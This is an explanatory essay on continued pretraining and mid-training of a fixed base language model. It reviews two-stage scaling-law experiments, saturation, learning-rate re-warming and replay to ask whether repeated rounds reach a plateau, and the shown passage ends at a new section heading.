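# Continued pretraining of a fixed base model: does repeated mid-training reach a performance plateau?

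## What it means to train the same base model again, and how gains can slow

Continued pretraining means training an existing language model further on a large new body of text. Developers do it to update the model's knowledge, to strengthen it in a field such as mathematics or programming, or to prepare it for the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. They can repeat the process many times on the same model. Whether later rounds are still worthwhile matters because the alternative, training a new model from scratch, usually costs far more.

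Continued pretraining further trains a *base model*, a language model that has been trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions or solve tasks. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Each training step changes the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely.

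The learning rate sets how large those shifts are. Developers usually raise it over a short warm-up, keep it high or lower it slowly for most of the run, and bring it down steeply at the end. Large steps make fast progress but keep the weights fluctuating around a good setting, so the rate has to fall before they can settle. The prediction error falls visibly during this final decay, which *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* describes as a "characteristic drop in loss". A finished base model has already been through this decay, so a developer who wants it to learn much more must normally raise the rate again (re-warming), which disturbs the settled weights. Part of the improvement at the end of any training stage also comes from the decay, not the new data.

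### The order of the stages

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the tokens, which are largely general web text. Mid-training then continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller and more selected mixture, often heavy in mathematics, code or long documents. *ReMiT* (2026) describes mid-training as a simultaneous shift towards better data and a learning rate near zero. Post-training comes last and changes the objective. It fine-tunes the model on example answers and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

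The open model OLMo 2 32B shows the usual pattern. Its learning rate rose to 0.0006, fell to a tenth of that over 6.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, and then fell linearly to zero during mid-training, according to the schedules collected in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Developers rarely switch entirely to new data. For Llama 3, Meta gave the new datasets it was testing 30% of the weight and the old pretraining mixture 70%, so that the model would not lose what it had already learned.

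Researchers use the terms "mid-training" and "continued pretraining" inconsistently. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and allows for several successive phases. Tu and colleagues distinguish it from continued pretraining, which, as they use the term, ignores both the state of the original run and its data mixture. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, finds the boundary blurry, but says that "continued pretraining" commonly refers to further training of someone else's finished model and "mid-training" to a stage planned from the start. The difference matters little for the question of returns because both run the same kind of training step on existing weights, so mid-training is best treated as one kind of continued pretraining.

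One reason to reuse a base model is that training a new one is expensive. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers can typically afford to train their large models only once. A further stage of training can be much smaller. The small model MiniCPM, for example, was trained on 1 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and then on 20 billion, or 2% as many, in its decay stage. Further training can also add facts from after the date the base model's training text ends, and strengthen the model in fields that the original text covered thinly or that a company cares about more than the original developer did.

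### Three things called "the same base"

Two models that "share a base" can be related in three different ways, only one of which is continued pretraining.

In the strict sense, training the same base model again means continuing to train the same weights. As Wolfe recounts, the software company Cursor made its Composer 2 model by taking the finished weights of Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, and training them further on a data mixture dominated by code. Composer 2 therefore started with what Kimi K2.5 had learned, along with any other effects of its long training on the weights.

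A developer can also reuse only the architecture, which fixes how many weights a model has and how they connect. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built models with the architectures of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B but started training from random weights. Because such a model inherits none of the original Llama model's training, better performance from it is not evidence about training an old base again, even though the two have the same capacity.

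A company can also keep the same base model and change only the post-training. It can release several products this way, each more capable than the last. This is hard for outsiders to distinguish from continued pretraining, because companies often announce a new version without saying which weights it started from.

### Loss on one short sentence

The standard measure of a base model is its loss, which is the average negative log probability it gives to the correct next token in held-out text (text that was not in its training data). A lower loss is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". In this example, each word is one token and the probabilities are invented. The model gives "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", "like" 0.25 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative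 natural logarithms are 2.30, 1.39 and 3.91, and their average, 2.53, is the loss on this sentence. If further training doubles the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 2.30.

Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and "loss" are two names for the same number. Here perplexity falls from 12.6 to 10, as if the model had been choosing among about 12.6 equally likely words and now chose among 10. In late 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the losses of OpenAI's base models, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's in response.

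### The curve, and three ways for gains to fade

As the number of training tokens grows, loss tends to fall along a power law:

L = E + A·D^(-α)

D is the number of tokens. E is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches but never passes. A sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast the gap closes. Suppose a base model has been trained on 1 trillion tokens, has a loss 0.5 above its floor, and has α = 0.1. Each doubling of the tokens multiplies the gap by 2^(-0.1), or about 0.933.

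| Total tokens | Gap above the floor | Gain from this doubling | Gain per added trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.500 | – | – |
| 2 trillion | 0.467 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 4 trillion | 0.435 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 8 trillion | 0.406 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

These are *diminishing returns*. Each doubling helps slightly less than the one before but takes twice as many tokens, so the gain per token drops fast. Halving the original gap takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times the data. With α = 0.05 it would take twenty, or about a million times the data, so a small change in the exponent greatly changes how much data is needed. If the exponent itself shrinks the longer a base model has already trained, an effect called *saturation*, later rounds of training help much less than the first curve would predict.

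A *plateau* means that further training brings no measurable gain on the chosen measure. The curve never goes quite flat, so a plateau partly depends on how finely one measures and how far apart the measurements are. If a test cannot resolve differences below 0.01, a developer who doubled the data every round on the curve above would, in theory, keep seeing gains for eighteen rounds. A developer who added 1 trillion tokens every round would see no gain by the fourth, because the step from 4 to 5 trillion gains just under 0.01. The second developer would report that the model had stopped improving, even though both have the same model on the same curve. This mistake is easy to make because developers who refresh a model on a schedule tend to use equal-sized updates.

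In a *reversal*, which the formula cannot produce, more training makes results worse. In one set of experiments that Wolfe summarises, researchers continued pretraining a model on single datasets and tracked its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The score kept improving with longer training on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. With FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks, the score rose early, peaked, and then fell.

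Another, less obvious reversal occurs when longer earlier training leaves a model worse off after a later stage. A single run can't reveal this, so researchers have to put two bases that trained for different lengths of time through an identical next stage and compare the results. With diminishing returns, the longer-trained base still finishes ahead, even if only slightly, whereas in a reversal it finishes behind. Yano and colleagues cite 2025 work by Springer and colleagues in which models trained on very large amounts of data became harder to fine-tune. One possible cause is loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new data after long training.

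### What could set the limit

A fuller version of the power law helps to sort the possible causes. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion weights:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D, as before, is the number of tokens. In this version, E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should correspond to the inherent unpredictability of the text. The second term is the extra loss of a perfectly trained model with only N weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. For a base of fixed size, the first two terms are constant and together form the floor in the shorter formula, so more tokens can reduce only the third term.

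So model size is one possible limit. Once the third term is small, only a bigger model can do much better on the same kind of text. Data is another possible limit. Hoffmann and colleagues never ran out of fresh text, and their D is the number of new tokens, so a developer who repeats old text or has only poor text left should not expect the same curve. New data on a different subject also changes what the model has to predict, which changes the floor.

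The formula has no term for the last candidate, the *training history of the weights*. Its data points come from separate runs, not from one model that was finished and later trained again, so the curve describes the loss a model reaches after D tokens in a single planned run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that even stopping a model partway through a long learning-rate schedule leaves it with a higher loss than a model whose schedule was planned to end there. Experiments are needed to determine whether two rounds of 1 trillion tokens match one run of 2 trillion, and the value of repeated mid-training depends on the answer.

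### Why the measures disagree about a plateau

A developer can judge a base model by its held-out loss, its benchmark scores, and its scores after post-training. If the loss barely changes after another round of training, the model may still have improved on the other two measures.

Loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. On ten yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time gets all ten right, with a loss of 0.51. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth gets one wrong, yet its loss is 0.10. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows analytically that perplexity does not always select the more accurate model, and that it selects a newer, more confident model only if accuracy has risen to match.

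The measured loss also depends on the choice of held-out text. For example, a round of training on mathematics may not lower the loss on news articles. OpenAI measures its models on code from its own codebase, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the score changes with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. This is a serious problem when comparing different model families, but a minor one when the same base is trained again, because it usually keeps its tokenizer.

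Post-training can raise benchmark scores while the loss of the base stands still. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of the base under each. He then fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, to that loss and to the release date. At a fixed loss the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open-weight models over the same period. Nineteen models are not many, and the fit cannot tell which change in method produced the rise. But Anthropic's models point the same way. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal version of the index, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss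 Curve*, reports. (Nearly identical losses do not prove that the three share a base, though they fit with it.)

A lower pretraining loss can even go with a worse finished model. Yano and colleagues pretrained models with several learning-rate schedules, fine-tuned each one on the same set of example answers, and tested them before and after fine-tuning. One schedule held the learning rate constant to the end instead of decaying it. At 8 billion weights, the model trained this way finished pretraining with a loss 0.127 higher than the best of the others, a gap that would take about four doublings of data to close on the invented curve above. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points higher than the best of the others. The order also flipped for models of 1 billion weights, including some trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times the compute-optimal amount for their size.

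Yano and colleagues' explanation is that decaying the learning rate leaves the weights in a sharp region of the loss, where small changes raise it steeply, while a constant rate leaves them in a flatter region that tolerates the changes fine-tuning makes. Curvature was two to three times higher in the models trained with decay. The constant rate's advantage after fine-tuning is small, around a point or less in most comparisons, and they did not go on to reinforcement learning, so the ranking might change again in a full pipeline. Still, a developer who picks the base model with the lowest loss after each round could be picking the one that is harder to improve in the next.

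## Two-stage experiments: how earlier training changes the return on new data

Several groups have put base models with different amounts of earlier training through the same next stage of training and compared how fast the loss on the new data falls. In most of these experiments, the longer-trained model ends with lower loss on the new data. Researchers disagree about whether it also gains less from each new token, and by how much.

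### From English to Python

In an early two-stage experiment at OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models on Python code starting from random weights, from weights pretrained on English text, or from weights pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. The model sizes and the amounts of Python each spanned four orders of magnitude. They trained each model until its loss on held-out Python stopped improving.

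They expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after training on D_F characters of Python. A model of the same size that starts from random weights needs more Python to reach the same loss, and the extra amount is the *effective data transferred*, D_T. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about 1,000 times D_F. As long as Python was scarce, a power law described the results well:

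D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

N is the number of weights. After pretraining on text, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Ten times as much Python data therefore raised the amount of transferred data only 1.5-fold and cut the ratio of transferred data to real data by a factor of 6.6, so pretraining helps most when the new data is scarce.

With more than 100 million characters of Python to train on, the smallest models, which had about 1 million weights, did better starting from random weights than after pretraining on text. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python a model of each size needs to learn nearly everything it can. Even with 10 or 100 times that amount, the small pretrained models still did worse than those trained from random weights. They called this *ossification*; their idea was that pretraining hardens the weights so that they no longer adapt well.

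Ossification reverses the benefit of pretraining, but the evidence for it is thin. It appeared only in small models, and Hernandez and colleagues allowed that large ones might behave differently. They also took their training settings from earlier work on English text and thought that better tuning might remove the effect. Most importantly for repeated mid-training, they compared pretraining with no pretraining and did not vary its length, a gap that Barnett (2024) pointed out in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*. Their result is therefore not evidence that a base trained on 10 trillion tokens learns worse than one trained on 1 trillion.

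### Varying the length of both stages

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (first titled *From Acceleration to Saturation*; revised in 2026), varied the length of both training stages. They made more than 450 training runs with models of six sizes, from 15 million to 1 billion weights. The first stage used D1 tokens of general web text, and the second used D2 tokens of either code or mathematical web pages. They estimate that mathematics and code made up only about 0.3% of the web text, so the second stage was a real change of subject. They measured loss on held-out text of the same kind as the second-stage data.

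The paper also reports *model growth* experiments, which enlarge the trained model before training it further on the same web text. One method, stacking, doubles the model's depth by copying its layers. Model growth reuses the old weights but changes the model's size, so these experiments give only indirect evidence about repeated mid-training of a fixed-size model.

The formula came from looking at one variable at a time. For each fixed D1, the loss fell as a power law in D2. The exponent of that power law shrank as D1 grew, in a straight line against the logarithm of D1. The factor in front of the power law shrank too, as a power law in D1. Putting these together gives:

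L = A · D1^(-α1) · D2^(-α2 + α3·log D1) + E

L is the loss after both stages, and E is again the floor. The factor A · D1^(-α1) describes how a longer first stage lowers the whole curve. α2 is the basic rate at which new tokens close the gap to the floor. The *interaction term*, α3·log D1, reduces this rate, so the scaling exponent for new tokens is α2 − α3·log D1. Saturation is the decline in this exponent as the first stage gets longer. If α3 were zero, a given number of new tokens would close the same fraction of the remaining gap for every base.

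### What one doubling of new data gains

To compare models of different sizes, Liew and Kato added the term B·N^(-β), where N is the number of weights. Their fitted coefficients for code are A = 15.062, α1 = 0.048, α2 = 0.126, α3 = 0.001, B = 27.234, β = 0.238 and E = 0.105. For their largest model, which has 1.09 billion weights, the size term is 0.193. Adding E gives 0.298, the lowest loss the formula allows for that model, however much code it is trained on.

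For a copy of this model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, the exponent for new tokens is 0.126 − 0.001 × ln(10 billion), or 0.103, and the factor A · D1^(-α1) is 4.99. After 20 billion tokens of code, the gap between the loss and its floor is 4.99 × (20 billion)^(-0.103), or 0.434. Doubling the code to 40 billion tokens multiplies the gap by 2^(-0.103), or 0.931, which lowers the loss by 0.030. The table shows the same calculation for longer first stages.

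| First stage (D1) | Exponent for new tokens | Gap after 20 billion tokens of code | Gain from doubling to 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 0.103 | 0.434 | 0.030 |
| 70 billion tokens | 0.101 | 0.414 | 0.028 |
| 10 trillion tokens (extrapolated) | 0.096 | 0.367 | 0.024 |

The longest first stage in these experiments was about 74 billion tokens. The last row extrapolates the formula to more than 100 times that length, so it is only an illustration.

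On these coefficients, longer pretraining somewhat reduces the gain from further training but does not come close to eliminating it. Seven times as much pretraining reduces the gain from the doubling by about 6%, and a thousand times as much reduces it by about 21%. Most of this reduction occurs because the longer-trained base is already closer to the loss floor, so closing the same percentage of the remaining gap lowers the loss by less. The shrinking exponent accounts for the rest. The longer-trained base still has the lower loss at the end of both stages in every row.

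The values in the table are approximate because the published coefficients are imprecise. Liew and Kato report α3 to one digit, so its true value could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0015. This alone can shift the gaps in the table by about 30% in either direction. The comparison between bases is less sensitive to this rounding. Across that range, the reduction in the gain stays between 5% and 8% for the 70-billion-token base and between 18% and 24% for the extrapolated one.

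A separate fit to the model with 0.1 billion weights gives stronger saturation, with code coefficients of α2 = 0.146 and α3 = 0.004. With these coefficients, lengthening the first stage from 1 billion to 9 billion tokens lowers the exponent by 14%, from 0.063 to 0.054. The coefficients fitted to all sizes together give a drop of only about 2% over the same range. It is much clearer that the exponent shrinks than how quickly it shrinks.

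### Rival formulas, replay and undecayed bases

Adding a term to a formula usually improves its fit, so Liew and Kato tested the interaction term by comparing their law with several alternatives. They left out one run at a time, fitted each formula to the other runs, and used it to predict the loss of the omitted run.

In the additive rival, each stage has its own separate term:

L = A · D1^(-α1) + F · D2^(-α2) + E

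In this form, doubling the new data lowers the loss by the same amount regardless of the base model's earlier training. Another alternative keeps the multiplicative form but sets α3 to zero. Barnett had also studied a hybrid, L = (A · D1^(-α1) + F) · D2^(-α2) + E. The constant F represents the part of the new subject that a model cannot learn from any amount of general pretraining.

The table gives the prediction errors for the 0.1-billion-weight base, in thousandths.

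| Formula | Code | Mathematics | Code with 25% replay | Code from an undecayed base | Stacking to twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative with interaction | 1.57 | 1.74 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 2.85 |
| Multiplicative, α3 = 0 | 2.10 | 3.15 | 2.22 | 2.37 | 7.82 |
| Hybrid | 2.25 | 3.34 | 2.22 | 2.37 | 7.75 |
| Additive | 3.91 | 7.44 | 4.65 | 4.32 | 10.32 |

The law with the interaction term has the lowest error in every column. Dropping the term raises the error by a third for code and nearly triples it for stacking. The additive formula has the highest error in every column.

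Liew and Kato also tested a law in which only the total number of tokens matters, L = A · (D1 + D2)^(-α) + E. Its errors were 21.3 thousandths for code and 23.5 thousandths for mathematics, more than ten times those of their own law. This is unsurprising, since a model learns less about code from a token of web text than from a token of code, but it means that two stages on different data can't be treated as one long run.

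Two columns of the table show tests of possible explanations for saturation. The first explanation is that the second stage overwrites useful old knowledge. Developers commonly counter this with replay, so Liew and Kato took a quarter of the second-stage data from the original web text. The interaction term still more than halved the error. The second explanation is that saturation comes from raising the learning rate again after its final decay. When they started some second stages from checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) taken before the decay, the law with the interaction term again fitted best. So neither the lack of replay nor the decay can be the whole cause, although these runs do not show whether either one affects the strength of the saturation.

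### Damage, or only a head start?

To look for a mechanism, Liew and Kato measured the norm of the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes as the weights move. In the second stage, it was generally larger for bases that had trained longer. They think long pretraining leaves the weights in a steep, sensitive region of the loss on the new data, where it is harder to make good updates. This is loosely consistent with Yano and colleagues' finding that decaying the learning rate leaves weights in a sharper region. Three other possible signs of trouble, the size of the weights, the variance of the training curves and a direct estimate of curvature, showed no clear trend with D1. Larger gradients accompany saturation but do not necessarily cause it.

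They also offer a toy model to show that an exponent can fall with the logarithm of D1. It treats knowledge as a tree of features in which each branch splits into k more. Features deeper in the tree are exponentially rarer, and the model being trained learns a feature the first time the feature appears in the data. Under these assumptions, the loss falls as a power law with exponent λ/log k, where λ sets how fast features become rarer with depth. A larger k gives a smaller exponent, because more of what remains to be learned is rare.

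The toy model then assumes that the first stage widens the tree, multiplying k by D1^δ for some small constant δ. The exponent becomes:

λ / (log k + δ·log D1)

For small δ, this is close to a constant minus a multiple of log D1, as in the fitted law. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about widening, for which Liew and Kato have no independent evidence. As D1 grows, the exact expression keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, whereas the fitted exponent α2 − α3·log D1 would eventually turn negative.

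The exponent can also fall for a simpler reason that involves no damage to the weights. Suppose that pretraining gives the base a head start worth K tokens of the new data, so that the loss is A · (D2 + K)^(-α) + E. If a researcher plots this loss against D2 alone, the slope gives an apparent exponent of α · D2/(D2 + K). With α = 0.1 and 20 billion new tokens, the apparent exponent is 0.067 for a base with a head start of 10 billion tokens and 0.017 for a base with a head start of 100 billion. The second base looks much more saturated, but its loss is lower than the first base's for any equal amount of new data.

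Work at Apple lends this reading some support. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, pretrained models of 100 million to 2.7 billion weights on a web corpus and then trained them further on single clusters of it, each gathering documents on similar subjects. At the centre of their law is a shared gap term:

A / (D2^α1 + c · D1^α2)

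Both stages add to the same denominator, so earlier tokens count as some amount of new data, and the fit determines how much. The full law also has terms for model size and for the limit of what general training alone can achieve. A longer first stage always lowers the predicted loss, but with unlimited new data every base model reaches the same minimum loss.

They fitted both laws to part of their runs and predicted the rest, which used larger models, longer training or both. The Apple law explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the held-out losses, and Liew and Kato's explained 91% to 95%. Part of this advantage may come from flexibility, since the Apple law has twelve adjustable coefficients and Liew and Kato's has seven, although testing on unseen runs guards against the worst overfitting. The choice of data also favoured a head-start account, because each cluster was a subset of the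 corpus the base model had already trained on. The result shows at least that a law in which long pretraining never does harm can predict two-stage losses as well as one in which the exponent decays.

### The floor, the crossover and other limits

The floor E in Liew and Kato's law is the same for every D1, so the law can describe long pretraining slowing a base's approach to the best possible loss, but not making that best possible loss worse. This limit comes from their choice of formula. Their starting conditions allowed each base its own floor, but none of the formulas they compared lets long pretraining raise it. In the additive alternative, the floor does depend on D1, but a longer first stage can only lower it. The law's good fit does not rule out a rising floor, because over a limited range of data, a curve heading for a higher floor flattens early and looks much like a curve with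 a smaller exponent. The small models in which Hernandez and colleagues saw ossification behaved more as if their floor had risen, since even 100 times the data that should have been enough did not bring them level.

Because of the interaction term, a longer second stage shrinks the benefit of the first, just as a longer first stage shrinks the exponent for new tokens. The exponent for D1 is α1 − α3·log D2, which reaches zero at a very large D2, equal to *e* to the power α1/α3. The law predicts that bases of every pretraining length have the same loss at that point, and that bases with less pretraining have lower loss beyond it.

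The published coefficients hardly constrain where this crossover lies. For code, the coefficients fitted to all model sizes put it at about 7 × 10^20 tokens, far beyond any conceivable training run. The coefficients fitted only to the 0.1-billion-weight model put it near 320 billion tokens, which large developers could easily reach.

Liew and Kato looked for the crossover directly, using stacked models because saturation is stronger in them. They doubled the size of a 15-million-weight model and trained it on up to 27.7 billion more tokens, nearly 2,000 per original weight. After 18.5 billion tokens, the base with the shortest first stage had a loss of 3.056 and the base with the longest had 3.064, with an estimated error of 0.004, which suggested a possible crossover. After 27.7 billion tokens, the losses were 3.056 and 3.054, with an error of 0.006, which no longer suggested one. They concluded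 that the data were too noisy to show whether a crossover occurs.

A larger pair of stacked models, grown from 0.5 billion to 1 billion weights, shows more clearly what happens before any crossover. One base had trained on 9 billion tokens and the other on 74 billion. After a further 148 billion tokens, the longer-trained model's loss was lower by 0.0083. This lead then shrank to 0.0060, 0.0052 and, at 258 billion tokens, 0.0043. The estimated error of each loss is 0.0012 to 0.0016, so each drop is weak evidence on its own, but the steady decline is what an interaction term predicts. The lead would stay constant under an additive law, and would shrink only slightly over this range under a multiplicative law without interaction.

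For the same pair of sizes, Liew and Kato also compared a grown 1-billion-weight model with one trained from random weights on as many tokens as the grown model's second stage. The grown model was better when the token count was small, but the model trained from scratch overtook it at larger counts, even though the comparison did not count the old base's training. They extrapolated that, for a base of 100 billion weights, the two methods would break even at about 13 trillion tokens in each stage. A developer who plans a very long second stage for an enlarged model might therefore get a better result by training from scratch. The comparison does not apply directly to mid-training at a fixed size, where the old weights already form a complete working model and developers usually add far fewer tokens than the base was trained on.

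Two more limits matter for repeated mid-training. Every run had only two stages. One could apply the law to a third stage by counting all earlier tokens as D1, but nobody has tested whether web text followed by code has the same effect as an equal amount of web text alone. The base models were also trained on far fewer tokens per weight than modern ones. The 1-billion-weight model saw at most 68 tokens per weight in its first stage. According to Seto and colleagues, developers now train even models of under 7 billion weights on 4 to 30 trillion tokens, which is at least 570 tokens per weight.

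### An additive law for long documents

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on a different kind of second stage. Developers often pretrain a model on short stretches of text, because long ones are expensive, and then continue on long ones so that it learns to use information from many pages back. The first stage in this experiment used sequences of about 4,000 tokens, and the second used about 32,000. The five model sizes ranged from 31 million to 821 million weights, excluding those that store the vocabulary. The first stage ran for 90 to 450 tokens per weight and the second for 10 to 50, in 109 combinations.

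Nearby text is enough to predict most words, so ordinary loss would barely change as a model got better at using distant text. Qiao and colleagues therefore used LongPPL, which is perplexity computed only on selected tokens. They selected a token if a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, predicted it well from the full document but much worse from only the few thousand tokens before it. In their test set of government reports, 1.4% of tokens qualified.

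An additive law fitted the logarithm of LongPPL best:

log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^β_s + B_l/D_l^β_l + C

D_s is the number of short-context tokens in the first stage, and D_l is the number of long-context tokens in the second. The law has a separate term for each, so the gain from new tokens does not depend on the length of the first stage. With the coefficients fitted to the four smaller sizes, doubling the long-context tokens from 20 billion to 40 billion lowers log(LongPPL) by 0.040 for every base model. Lengthening the first stage of the largest model from 74 billion to 370 billion tokens lowers it by a further 0.22, and this advantage stays constant throughout the second stage. Under this law, returns diminish within each stage, but there is no saturation in the sense of Liew and Kato.

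Qiao and colleagues chose between formulas by how well each predicted models larger than those used to fit it. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a formula predicts. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value is worse than guessing the average. The last column covers the largest model, trained at a constant learning rate to about 100 billion long-context tokens, eight times the maximum in the fitted data. Each measurement in that column is an average over the model's four latest checkpoints, to reduce noise.

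| Formula | Second-largest model | Largest model | Largest model, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Both stages pooled at an exchange rate | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Interaction between the two stages | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Interaction between model size and new tokens | 0.76 | 0.72 | −0.28 |

The additive law is the only one that predicts well in all three tests. Its strongest result is on the long run, where its average error was 0.66%.

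This does not refute Liew and Kato, whose interaction term Qiao and colleagues did not try. Instead, Qiao and colleagues linked the two stages by adding the two data terms and raising the sum to a power k, which the fit could set no higher than 2. When k is 1, the formula is the additive law. When k is above 1, a longer first stage reduces the gain from new tokens, as saturation would. Every fit set k to the limit of 2, so the smaller models showed some sign of the interaction, but the formula predicted the larger models no better overall than the additive law did. Qiao and colleagues say that their tests do not rule out interactions.

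Their law also cannot be used to predict where gains end. Its offset C is negative (−0.82 when fitted to the four smaller sizes), although log(LongPPL) cannot be below zero. They treat the law as a description of the measured range and warn against reading C as a floor. When they constrained C to be zero or more, the R² of the prediction for the largest model fell to −0.10.

Overall performance did not plateau within the measured range. On RULER, a set of synthetic tests of finding and combining facts in long texts, the largest model's average score rose throughout the run to 100 billion tokens. Tasks of medium difficulty improved a lot, one of them from 51% to 71%, while the easiest retrieval task stayed at its maximum and the hardest stayed near zero. The benefit remained after supervised fine-tuning on 4.2 billion tokens. The average on four long-document benchmarks was then 26.5 for the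 checkpoint with 8 billion long-context tokens and 30.0 for the one with 99 billion, although each checkpoint was fine-tuned only once.

The average score of the network's retrieval heads, the parts that copy words from the relevant place in a long text, did level off. It rose quickly and then stopped improving after about 25 billion tokens. RULER scores kept climbing for another 75 billion, so a developer who watched only the retrieval heads would have ended the run too early.

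### Why the two laws may differ

The most obvious difference is in what the model learns in the second stage. General web text overlaps with code because both contain English, and a model that has learned to follow an argument or a list has learned something useful for programs. When two stages cover partly the same things, a longer first stage leaves less to learn in the second. Long text adds a separate skill, because a model trained only on 4,000-token sequences has had no practice with information from further back. More short text improves its general command of language but doesn't give it that practice. Separate terms are a natural way to describe this, although Qiao and colleagues did not test the explanation.

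The difference in measures adds to this contrast. Liew and Kato averaged the loss over all the tokens in held-out code, so their loss reflects any overlap between the stages in full. LongPPL excludes almost everything that a model can predict from nearby words, which includes most of what the two stages have in common. The same models could therefore follow an additive law in LongPPL while their ordinary loss saturates.

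The two groups also tested their formulas on different tasks. Liew and Kato compared how well formulas filled in a missing run at one model size, while Qiao and colleagues compared how well they predicted results for larger models. An interaction term can describe a real regularity at one size and still give wrong predictions at another if its strength changes with size. The disagreement between Liew and Kato's own fits suggests that it might.

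Differences in the learning rate could also contribute. Liew and Kato raised it to its original peak for the second stage, while Qiao and colleagues continued from the low rate at the end of the first. But results from undecayed checkpoints, where training also avoided a jump in the learning rate, still supported an interaction term.

The long-context experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect a weak interaction. It used heavily trained base models, which makes it more relevant to modern models, but its first stages varied only fivefold in length at each model size. In the worked example for code, a sevenfold difference changed the gain from a doubling by 0.002. The additive law's typical error on the largest model was 1.7% of log(LongPPL), or roughly 0.014, about seven times that change. If saturation in long-context training were as weak as in the code example, these runs could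 not have detected it.

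## One model updated many times: learning rates, replay and monthly web data

Another round of continued pretraining may bring little gain because of how the developer ran it, even if the base model has not reached its limit. A poor choice of learning rate, share of old data or new data can limit the gains from training that would otherwise have helped.

### Restarting a base whose learning rate has decayed

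In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) measured what happens at a restart. They first trained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English collection of web pages, books, code and papers. The learning rate peaked at 0.0003 and decayed to a tenth of that. They then continued training on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web pages.

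The simplest way to resume training is to keep the learning rate constant at the low value where it ended. On German, the model trained this way learned less than any other, but it also lost the least of what it had learned from the Pile. On SlimPajama, it did better than a model kept at the peak rate throughout, but worse than models whose rate rose and then decayed again.

Re-warming speeds up learning but at first raises the loss on old data. To separate this effect from that of changing the data, Ibrahim and colleagues also re-warmed a model on the Pile itself. Its loss on held-out Pile text still rose, by up to 0.1 when the learning rate returned to 0.0003 and by up to 0.2 when it went to 0.0006. With SlimPajama as the new data, the same two rates raised the Pile loss by 0.35 and 0.45. Re-warming alone therefore explains a good part of the initial rise in loss, and the models were slow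 to recover from it. A developer who measured the model too early in a round would think that the new training had harmed it.

*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a formula that helps to explain the rise. When the data stay the same, the loss after t steps is:

L(t) = L0 + A · S1^(-α) − C · S2

L0, A, C and α are fitted constants. S1 is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far. S2 grows when the rate falls and shrinks when it rises. Training at a low rate adds little to S1, so the loss barely changes. Re-warming removes the S2 built up by the earlier decay, so the loss jumps. Lowering the rate again, or re-decaying, restores S2. Because S1 has grown in the meantime, the model should end with a lower loss than it had before the restart. On this account, the jump in loss is temporary only if the developer lowers the rate again.

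The speed of the re-warming mattered little. Ibrahim and colleagues raised the learning rate over 0%, 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the training steps, and the models had similar losses after 50 billion tokens. Jumping straight to the peak rate (0%) caused a temporary spike in the loss.

### One update compared with full retraining

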